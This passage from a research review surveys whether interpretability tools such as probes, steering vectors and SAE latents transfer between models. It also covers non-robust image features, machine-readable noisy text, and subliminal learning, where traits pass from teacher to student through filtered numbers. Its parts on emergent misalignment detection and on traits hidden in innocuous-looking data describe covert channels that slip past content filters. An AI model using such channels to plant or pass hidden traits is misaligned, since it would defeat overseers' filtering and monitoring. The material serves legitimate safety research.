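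Probes also transferred well. Chen and colleagues built probes from 1 to 50 SAE latents of Pythia-70M and applied them to Pythia-160M on eight classification tasks. Without retraining, the probes beat randomly chosen latents on most tasks, and with retraining they nearly matched probes built on the larger model's own SAE. A dense probe, which uses the whole activation vector, was also about as accurate after transfer as one trained on the larger model, so a probe didn't have to consist of a few separate latents to transfer well.

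Steering was less reliable. The researchers took the difference between one Gemma model's average activations on text in another European language and in English. They mapped this direction into the other Gemma model and used it to try to change the language of its replies to 163 prompts. The mapped direction did about as well as the target model's own direction for some languages but had almost no effect for others. It tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

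### Structural, semantic and functional features

The same study gives some evidence about which latents transfer. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping each one's structure but changing its topic. They called a latent structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. For example, a latent for the last comma in a list is structural because it is active whether the list is of fruit or of pets, whereas a latent for fruit is semantic. They then measured how closely each latent's contribution to next-token predictions in GPT-2 small correlated with its contribution after it was moved into GPT-2 medium.

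Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. A comma in a list and a fruit are both easy to name, so having a name isn't enough to make a feature portable. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model may use its extra dimensions for increasingly specific subjects, while the structure of language takes up a similar core in both models. Frequency might also contribute, because structural latents are active whatever the subject and so are probably active more often. The division into structural and semantic latents is rough, since it depends on how well the rewriting model kept each sentence's structure.

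A few of the structural latents resembled the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found easier to describe by their effects. In GPT-2 small, two of them had weights typical of a feature that adjusts the model's confidence, and a third reduced the activity of an attention head. All three kept these properties in GPT-2 medium, although the third also increased the activity of a different head there. This is weak evidence that features can transfer without a description based on their input. However, three latents, chosen because similar features were already known to recur, can't show how undescribed features transfer in general.

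### Eleven models and two read-out tools

Chen and colleagues compared only models of the same family, which had the same tokenizer and similar training data. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested 11 language models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs of models, they built a tool on the source model and used it on the target model.

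One tool was a direction for correctness. For each of 50 questions with known answers, the researchers took the source model's activation for the correct answer and subtracted its average activation for the wrong answers. They then averaged these differences. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they chose the answer whose activation lay furthest along the direction. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The other tool was a sentiment probe, made from the difference between the average activation for 50 positive film reviews and the average for 50 negative ones.

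The map was a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its basic version used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine datasets. Another version added unlabelled text of the kind that the tool reads, either the candidate answers to 200 questions per dataset or 256 reviews. The researchers never used the target's labels to build a carried tool. For correctness they reported recovery,

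$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy of carried tool} - \text{accuracy without it}}{\text{accuracy of target's own tool} - \text{accuracy without it}} .$$

Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, answers 52% of the ARC questions correctly without a tool and 78% with its own. A carried tool that reached 75% would have a recovery of 23/26, or 88%. A tool that makes the answers worse has a negative recovery. These were the average results:

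| Data used to fit the map | Recovery, ARC | Recovery, TruthfulQA | Accuracy, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled text of the tool's own kind | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar text from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions, but carrying a random direction | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

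The target's own sentiment probe averaged 89.5%, so the transferred probe was just as good when the map was fitted on suitable text. The 16% for ARC is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC. Those questions came without answers, whereas the correctness tool reads a question followed by an answer, so the map had no examples of how activations differ between a good answer and a bad one.

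The researchers also tested a direction involved in refusing requests, which followed the same pattern.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried building a correctness direction in the target from the same unlabelled answers, using the direction along which the answers varied most. It did worse on ARC than using no tool and recovered 86% on TruthfulQA. A sentiment probe built the same way was 22 points less accurate than the target's own. On ARC, the carried direction was about as good as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. With more labels, the target's own tool was better, so carrying a tool over is mainly useful when labels are scarce.

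### Deriving the coverage score

The dependence on the map's data follows from how ridge regression works. Let $X$ hold the source's activations on the prompts used to fit the map, one row per prompt, with the average subtracted, and let $Y$ hold the target's activations on the same prompts. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

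$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y .$$

Suppose the two models really do correspond linearly, so that the target's activation is $Cx$ whenever the source's is $x$, apart from a constant and some noise. Then $Y = XC^\top$, and the weights become

$$W = S\,C^\top, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X .$$

Mapping a tool $\delta$ that is a difference between two averages into the target gives $W^\top\delta = C S \delta$. Building the tool directly in the target from the same examples would give $C\delta$. The two results differ only by the factor $S$, which depends only on the data and the penalty.

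To see what $S$ does, choose axes along which the training activations vary independently. Let $s$ be the variation along one axis, meaning the sum of the squared distances from the average. Along that axis, $S$ multiplies the tool by

$$\frac{s}{s + \lambda} .$$

If $s$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the tool's component along the axis survives almost unchanged. If $s$ is zero, the component disappears. Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score as the share of the tool's length that remains:

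$$c = \frac{\lVert S\delta \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert} .$$

Take a tool $\delta = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. Let the training data have a variation of 99 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and let the penalty be 1. The factors are 99/100 = 0.99 and 1/2 = 0.5, so

$$S\delta = (2.97,\; 2.00), \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{2.97^2 + 2.00^2}}{5} \approx \frac{3.58}{5} \approx 0.72 .$$

If $C$ leaves vectors unchanged, the target's own tool is (3, 4) and the carried tool is (2.97, 2.00), which points 19 degrees away from it. The carried tool should still work, but less well. If added prompts raise the variation along the second axis to 99, the carried tool becomes (2.97, 3.96), with a coverage of 0.99 and exactly the same direction as the target's own tool.

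A readable feature can fail completely for the same reason. Suppose the second axis stands for favourableness and the map's data never varied along it. The map then turns a sentiment tool $(0, 4)$ into $(0, 0)$, even though both models represent favourableness and the feature is easy to name. The map fitted only on mathematics problems came close to this, since school mathematics contains few opinions. The sentiment probe's average coverage was 0.30, and the carried probe was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

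Armstrong and colleagues also prove a general bound. If $\theta$ is the angle between the carried tool and the target's own, ignoring noise, then

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and grows if the correspondence $C$ shrinks the tool compared with other directions. In the example with a coverage of 0.72, $\kappa$ is 1 and the bound allows an angle of up to 44 degrees, so the actual 19 degrees is well within it.

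Across all pairs of models and versions of the map, the rank correlation between coverage and performance was 0.71 on ARC, 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. These correlations largely reflect the difference between good and bad choices of training text. For a fixed version of the map, coverage mostly failed to predict which pairs of models would do well. Coverage scores also aren't directly comparable across tools. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, coverage was 0.58 for ARC and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, but recovery was 16% and 77%.

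The derivation assumes that the models correspond linearly. A nonlinear map predicted the target's activations only slightly better, which supports the assumption for the kinds of data the map was fitted on. A map fitted on one of the nine kinds of question explained about 48% of the variation in the target's activations on new questions of that kind, but on the other eight it did worse than always predicting the average. A single map fitted on all nine did almost as well on each kind as the map fitted on that kind alone.

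The derivation doesn't depend on whether people can describe the tool. An opaque direction has the same error bound as a readable one with equal coverage and $\kappa$. This fits the common-cause hypothesis better than the idea that interpretability itself helps. Readable features could still do better on average if they vary more in ordinary text. Coverage might also explain some of Chen and colleagues' results, since they fitted their stitches on general web text, where features for rare languages and specialised subjects would vary little. They didn't test this.

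### Random directions that work as well

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, here writing insecure code. Syed trained models from four families on this task and, in each, found a direction that separated misaligned from aligned activations almost perfectly. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the spillover of code into its answers by 21 to 51 points, and a comparison with secure code confirmed that the effect was specific to the content. Directions mapped from other families with ridge regression reduced the spillover by up to 46 points.

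But random directions, and directions at right angles to the mapped one, worked about as well, so the large reduction is not evidence that the misalignment feature itself transferred. A strong enough push in almost any direction may disrupt an unwanted behaviour. Picking the correct answer out of four is harder to do by accident, and random directions failed that test in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments. The two studies also used different features and different data for their maps, and either difference may have contributed to the disagreement. Syed recommends looking for misalignment directions within each model being audited.

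### Model size and depth

Evidence on model size is also mixed. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) reports in *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* that steering with carried directions succeeds for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. But the advantage over other methods is small. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) gives Agarwal's success rates over 20 ordered pairs of five models as 71.0% for carried directions, 68.0% for the target model's own directions and 65.7% for the baseline. With so few models, the advantage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14).

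Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, found that steering vectors from smaller models can control larger ones, and that one linear map can serve several concepts. For most of Armstrong and colleagues' tools, model size made little difference once the map had suitable data, but it mattered for the ARC tool. Tools from the two smallest models, with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered from −25% to 89%, while those from every model with at least 2.6 billion recovered 86% or more. A small model may have a poor direction for correctness, which even a perfect map wouldn't fix. On ARC, the two smallest models' own directions either barely improved their ordinary answers or made them worse.

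The depth at which a map connects the models also matters. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. It split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Similarity between models, measured by linear CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that findings about how models process their input should carry over to other models, but findings about late layers probably won't. Armstrong and colleagues found a milder decline. Their maps explained 62% of the variation in the target's activations a quarter of the way through the network and 34% at the end, and linear CKA was still 0.76 in the last layer.

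### Shared information with little effect

Usama and Chang also tested whether the information that models share affects their answers. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then used it to predict another model's success. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for probes trained on shuffled labels and 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome. They then removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on. Only 1.5% of predictions changed in the original test, and 5.5% in a larger one that used the problems most models had solved.

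The original test was very limited, because all 14 models in the main group had solved only five of the 800 problems. Removing a single linear region could also miss information that a model stores in other forms. The result may be less surprising than it appears, because a probe for future success might mostly detect how hard a problem looks, and a model that lost this information could still work out the same answer. The transferred signal was also weak, only about three points better than always predicting the more common outcome.

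Still, the experiment shows a limit of the read-out tests. Armstrong and colleagues used their correctness and sentiment directions only to read the target model's activations, never to change its behaviour. A probe can transfer because both models encode a property, even if one of them does not use it.

### Reading and steering favour different directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and steering directly. They used three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two main concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For each concept they constructed a family of directions

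$$w \propto (\Sigma + \gamma I)^{-1} \Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within a class. When $\gamma$ is very large, $w$ points along $\Delta\mu$. When it is small, $w$ avoids directions in which members of the same class differ a lot.

For example, let the averages differ by $\Delta\mu = (2, 1)$, with a variance within each class of 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and no correlation between the axes. With $\gamma = 0$, the direction is proportional to (2/16, 1/1) = (0.125, 1), which is the best probe if activations follow a bell curve within each class. It gives the first axis little weight because the difference of 2 there is small compared with the standard deviation of 4. Given a random member of each class, it ranks them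 correctly 79% of the time, compared with 67% for $\Delta\mu$. But the probe's direction is 56 degrees away from $\Delta\mu$, so moving an activation along it mainly changes the second axis, while the class averages differ mainly along the first.

The real models showed the same division. The best probes ranked 96 to 98% of pairs correctly, compared with 60 to 89% for $\Delta\mu$. Steering worked best with directions closer to $\Delta\mu$. When Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength so that both directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, the best probe for truthfulness had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$, though some directions between them did better.

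A probe and a steering vector also need different maps. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map from A to B carries it forward. A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score. To apply A's rule to B, one first has to map B's activation back to A:

$$w \cdot x_A \approx w \cdot (M_{B \to A}\, x_B + b) = (M_{B \to A}^\top w) \cdot x_B + w \cdot b .$$

The transferred probe is therefore $M_{B \to A}^\top w$. Chen and colleagues' formula for transferring an SAE uses the same two rules, mapping the encoder through $P_\downarrow$ and the decoder through $P_\uparrow$.

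Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on ordinary text and tested both concepts on six ordered pairs of models. Probes mapped into the target model kept 81 to 91% of the advantage over chance that the target's own probes had. Mapped steering directions kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions, a smaller share than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because probe scores are close to their maximum and have little room to differ. On a scale without a maximum, the probes kept 65 to 79% and were ahead in 9 of the 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

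The maps may account for some of the lost steering effect. They explained 48 to 70% of the variation in activations on ordinary text but only 13 to 47% on text about the concepts, the kind of shortfall the coverage score measures. Adding unlabelled reviews and answers to the maps' training data would show how much of the loss remains. The comparison still matters for any claim about which features are portable, because the best probe and the best steering direction for "truthfulness" are different directions that transfer to different degrees.

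### The missing comparison with opaque features

These studies show that many directions with a known meaning transfer between models, at least when the models correspond linearly in the region the map covers. Whether such directions transfer better than opaque ones remains untested, because the studies used random directions as controls rather than features that the model uses but no one has described.

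A random direction is an especially weak baseline in Armstrong and colleagues' tests. The activations in their models varied in only about 20 independent ways, within spaces of thousands of dimensions, so a random direction probably lies mostly where there is little activity to map. The researchers also tested whether a random direction carried into the target model ranked answers by correctness, though there was no reason to expect it to do so even in the source model. Its failure confirms that the carried correctness direction is specific, but the test doesn't show whether the random direction kept whatever effect it had in the source.

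A fair comparison would start with latents that have no good description but whose removal changes the source model's predictions. Each would be paired with a readable latent that has a similar frequency, a similar effect on predictions and similar coverage by the map. One could then add each latent's direction to the source model and its mapped version to the target, and measure how closely the resulting changes in next-token probabilities agree. Chen and colleagues' method already maps every latent in a dictionary, including any that nobody can describe, and jointly trained dictionaries suggest that models share many undescribed latents. The calculation behind the coverage score gives no reason to expect readable latents to transfer better. If they did, the explanation would have to be something about them other than frequency, importance or coverage.

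## Predictive patterns that people cannot see: do they transfer?

The stitching studies compared readable features with random directions. A fairer comparison is with patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that standard image datasets contain such patterns, that networks learn them, and that networks of different designs seem to learn some of the same ones. This is the best-known evidence that a feature can transfer without making sense to people.

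### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho ,$$

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still does so after the least favourable small change $\delta$ to every image:

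$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, usually ones that people would hardly notice. A non-robust feature is clearly useful but not robustly useful. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the ears and the invisible grid both have a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but a small change to each photograph can make the grid indicate the wrong label every time, which lowers its second average to −1.

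These definitions use the limit on the size of the changes as a proxy for what people can see. They don't refer to people directly, so "non-robust" only approximately means "invisible".

A faint pattern can predict the label very well if it varies little within each class. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which the measurements for each class follow a bell curve. For a single measurement $x$ with averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in the two classes and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-odds are

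$$\log\frac{P(y = 1 \mid x)}{P(y = -1 \mid x)} = \frac{2\mu x}{\sigma^2} .$$

Suppose a visible pattern has $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, and an independent faint one has $\mu = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.005$. Used alone, the visible pattern gives the right class 84% of the time and the faint one 98%. In a typical image of the first class, the visible pattern contributes 2 to the log-odds and the faint one contributes 8. A change of 0.02 reverses the faint pattern, so the total falls from 10 to −6 and the classifier changes its answer, although the visible pattern is intact.

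### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns by building training sets in which only non-robust features predicted the label. They gave each training image a new class and changed the image slightly, so that a standard network assigned it to that class. To a person, the result looks like an ordinary picture with the wrong label, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained another network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

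They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with a version of ImageNet that has nine groups of animals. In one training set they chose each new class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, under which every dog might become a cat and every cat a ship. These were the accuracies on ordinary photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
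|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New classes chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but more convincing evidence. With random classes, the changed images might contain a little visible information about the new class, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that a network can gain a little accuracy this way. Under the fixed rule, visible features reduce accuracy, because a network that had learned to call everything dog-shaped a cat would get ordinary dogs wrong almost every time. An accuracy of 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, therefore has to come from patterns that people don't see.

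A related experiment suggests that the altered images pass on more than quirks of the network used to make them. The researchers adjusted unrelated photographs until a network's last-layer activations matched those for the original training images. New networks trained on the adjusted photographs had good accuracy on ordinary ones, even when their architecture differed from that of the network used to make the adjustments.

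If two networks use the same faint patterns, a change that reverses a pattern should mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also measured how often changes that misled the ResNet-50 misled a normally trained network of each architecture. Architectures with higher accuracy in the first test were also misled more often in the second. Five architectures are too few to estimate how strong this relationship is, but its direction is consistent with the networks having learned similar patterns. Not all errors come from such patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that did not mislead other networks, and networks trained on images with those changes did not become good classifiers.

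These experiments show that a feature can recur across architectures and work on new photographs of the same kind without meaning anything to people. They don't show that such a feature transfers as well as an interpretable one.

### Are robust features more universal?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared the two kinds of feature directly in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They trained several ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, making some more robust by training them on images with small worst-case changes. For each network, they used a method from Ilyas and colleagues to adjust unrelated photographs so that only that network's features pointed to the right class. A separately trained, ordinary ResNet-50 then classified these test images. If it did well, it presumably had features similar to those of the network used to make them.

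The ordinary network was right 58% of the time when the images carried the features of another ordinary network. It was right 80% of the time with features from a slightly robust network, 69% with those from a moderately robust one, and 56% with those from the most robust one. Springer and colleagues' conclusion that robust features are more universal holds for mild robustness, but universality did not keep rising as the networks became more robust. They did not measure interpretability, but relied on earlier findings that people can interpret robust features more easily.

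The test may also underrate non-robust features. Matching an ordinary network's activations takes only small adjustments, so those images still look like the unrelated photographs they started from. An image with the faint patterns of a cat might still plainly show a ship. The 58% result therefore came despite conflicting visible content, whereas images made with the more robust networks look more like the right class.

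Springer and colleagues also asked whether faint, non-robust features are fragments of visible things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They trained networks on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and tested them on images carrying only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have scored no better than chance, or below chance after training with the fixed rule. On the nine-class ImageNet images, networks trained with the fixed rule scored 22 to 24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 they scored only 11 to 14%, compared with 10% for guessing. Some non-robust features therefore seem to be small parts of something people would recognise, and might become readable on closer study. The CIFAR-10 result is too weak to suggest that this is true of most of them.

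### Changing the architecture or the objective

All of these networks learned to predict class labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with networks that learned from images without labels. One used contrastive learning on altered versions of the same picture. Another filled in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learned to remove added noise. The researchers trained each on images that carried either robust or non-robust features, fitted a linear probe for the image classes, and tested it on ordinary photographs. They reported relative usefulness,

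$$\text{relative usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on images with only these features}}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images}} .$$

On CIFAR-10, robust features had a relative usefulness of at least 0.79 under every objective, while non-robust features scored 0.43 under contrastive learning and 0.31 in the worst case. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Robust features never fell below 0.67 there. Non-robust features scored 0.65 when the network learned from labels, but below 0.15 under contrastive learning and diffusion.

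This comes close to comparing visible and invisible patterns that predict equally well. In Ilyas and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 experiments with labels, the two kinds of feature had nearly the same relative usefulness (0.85 and 0.82). The difference appeared only when the objective changed.

Architecture affected transfer much less than the training objective did. Li and colleagues found that changes that misled a ResNet-50 trained on labels also tended to mislead a DenseNet and an Inception network trained on labels. The same changes seldom misled a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning, despite its identical architecture. So a researcher who varies only the architecture will find faint patterns more widely shared than a researcher who varies only the objective.

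Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and deny that they are real features. Whether they are real depends on what "real" means, since they do predict the labels of new photographs. They probably fail to transfer to networks trained without labels because those networks have little use for a pattern that mainly helps predict labels. A dog's outline helps a network fill in a hidden patch of the picture, but a barely measurable variation in the dog's pixels helps very little. If so, visible features transfer better because they are useful for more tasks. This fits the common-cause hypothesis and Huh and colleagues' argument that broad training leaves fewer representations for a network to learn.

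### Images that one model treats as equivalent

Networks also differ in what they ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound whose activations at one stage of a model match those of a natural one. Later stages then respond to both in the same way, even if the two look or sound completely different to a person. Springer and colleagues built their test images in a similar way.

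People often could not recognise metamers from the late stages of many vision and hearing models at all. Other models often failed too, and the better they recognised a given model's metamers, the better people tended to recognise them. Feather and colleagues take this as a sign that each model ignores some differences that its task doesn't require it to ignore.

This is some of the more direct evidence for a link between transfer and human understanding, and it doesn't contradict the experiments with relabelled images. Training to predict labels rewards every network for using a faint but predictive pattern. How a network responds to strange images that never occur in the data may not affect its predictions on the training data, so training leaves networks free to differ in those responses. Models can therefore share patterns that people can't recognise when the data and task favour them,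 while other such patterns can be peculiar to one model.

### Unreadable text

Language models can also extract information from text that looks like noise. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned ordinary sentences into strings that two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could translate back. One sentence about a company's share price became a jumble of punctuation, code and pieces of German, with several of the original words scattered through it. The researchers then gave such strings to five other models, along with plain English questions about them. As a control, they shuffled the words of each original sentence and inserted special characters.

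| Text given to the five other models | Facts about invented things | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable version | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with inserted characters | 54% | 27% |

The models had no part in producing the strings, so the information in them must be usable by models with different designs and training data. But the strings are better described as damaged English than as a language that only models can read, because much of the information is still in ordinary words. Models could answer over half of the factual questions from shuffled words alone. Duan and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest effect on a model's activations were mostly from the original sentence, and that excluding those tokens from the strings reduced performance considerably. The surrounding noise evidently helps too, since models scored about 26 percentage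 points higher with the unreadable versions than with the shuffled ones on both tests.

Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replacing the instructions with unreadable versions. On a broad set of questions, the models scored 0.55, 0.61 and 0.75, almost the same as after training on readable instructions. However, training with no instructions gave 0.52, 0.58 and 0.63, so the two smaller models gained little from the instructions in either form. A separate maths test is more informative, because models trained on unreadable problems solved 32% of new unreadable ones, compared with 21% for models trained on the readable versions. The unreadable strings therefore have some regularities of their own that carry over to new strings, though the test can't distinguish learning these regularities from practice at finding words in noise.

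### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Transfer can also occur when one language model learns from another's output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls, then trained a student model, a copy of the original, on the remaining output. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. A person would see no connection between the numbers and owls, so the pattern that carries this easily understood preference is opaque.

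The effect also occurred when the data was code or written reasoning instead of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can acquire skills as well as preferences from unrelated data. In one case, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect for preferences to a single direction in the activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations by a nearly constant vector. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in much the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. When the researchers replaced the instruction with other vectors, including random ones, the students learned these too, but only meaningful vectors gave them a trait that people could recognise.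 A direction evidently doesn't need to be interpretable to transfer between copies of one model.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for a student and teacher that start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Suppose a little training moves the teacher's weights to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs that the student will copy, so that the teacher's training changed those outputs by $J\Delta$. If the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step, with learning rate $\eta$, is

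$$s = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \Delta \cdot s = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever data it copies. If the teacher took one gradient step to reduce a loss $L$, such as its failure to prefer owls, then $\Delta = -\eta_T \nabla L$ and

$$\nabla L \cdot s = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

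For a small enough step, the student's loss on the trait falls too, unless the teacher's training had no effect on the copied outputs.

For example, suppose a trait has the score $2\theta_1 + \theta_2$, and the teacher's training raises it by changing the weights by $(2, 1)$. The student copies only the output $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, which rose by 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's step is $(0.5, -0.5)$. This raises its output by 1 and its trait score by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Now suppose a student has a different starting point, where the trait score is $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2$. The same step changes its score by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it moves away from the trait while copying the teacher just as well.

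*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result, because it guarantees only the first step and the derivatives change as training continues. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested later steps with handwritten digits. Their networks had ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit in training, but it correctly classified an average of 55% of real digits over 100 runs.

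The student's training steps were almost unrelated to those that would have improved its digit classification. The average cosine similarity was under 0.01, and only 78% of steps pointed even slightly in the right direction. But this slight alignment, repeated over many steps, was enough to transfer most of what the student learned about digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that improved classification, accuracy fell to chance (10%), while the student copied the teacher as well as before.

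In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a further limit for this experiment. The number of meaningless outputs caps how many independent directions of the teacher's last hidden layer can reach the student, so more outputs should transfer more. They also found that a shared starting point was necessary in this setting.

### Teachers and students with different starting points

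In language models, the shared starting point helped but was not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differ in known ways, such as the random weights before any training or the order of the training text. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered numbers, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

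| Difference between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the smaller effects are far too common to be chance. When both the weights and the order differed, 5,010 students exceeded every control. When the analysis was shuffled, more than 586 did so only 5% of the time. But the typical rise was over 40 times smaller than for identical models, even counting only the students in which transfer was clearest. In OLMo models, identical models had a smaller advantage (9.6 points, against 2 to 3 for the others), and sharing random starting weights helped no more than sharing the training text.

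Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number lists. A Llama model trained on those lists gave cats as its answer a few percent of the time, up from none in 1,000 answers. A Qwen model trained on the same lists did so 57 to 80% of the time. Each setting had only one run, though smaller experiments gave the same pattern.

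OLMo and Qwen both represent a love of cats, but that preference probably affects their choice of numbers differently. Blank and colleagues found that adding a model's own trait vector made that model better at predicting the numbers it had written under the trait. Adding OLMo's vector for the same trait made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Some of the signal is in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. The random lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer between identical Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% between identical OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across responses largely removed the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models.

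Transfer between models became much easier when the student was given the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues then found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, with no consistent advantage for identical ones. But these include probabilities for animal names, even when the text mentions no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's top ten or so tokens, removing animal names eliminated almost all transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but some transfer remained between identical models. Most of what transferred between different models was therefore readable in the teacher's probabilities rather than in the text.

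Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and usually when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues found transfer with all the weights trained, so low-rank fine-tuning isn't necessary. But the strength of the effect does depend on details of training unrelated to the trait.

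### What two models have to share

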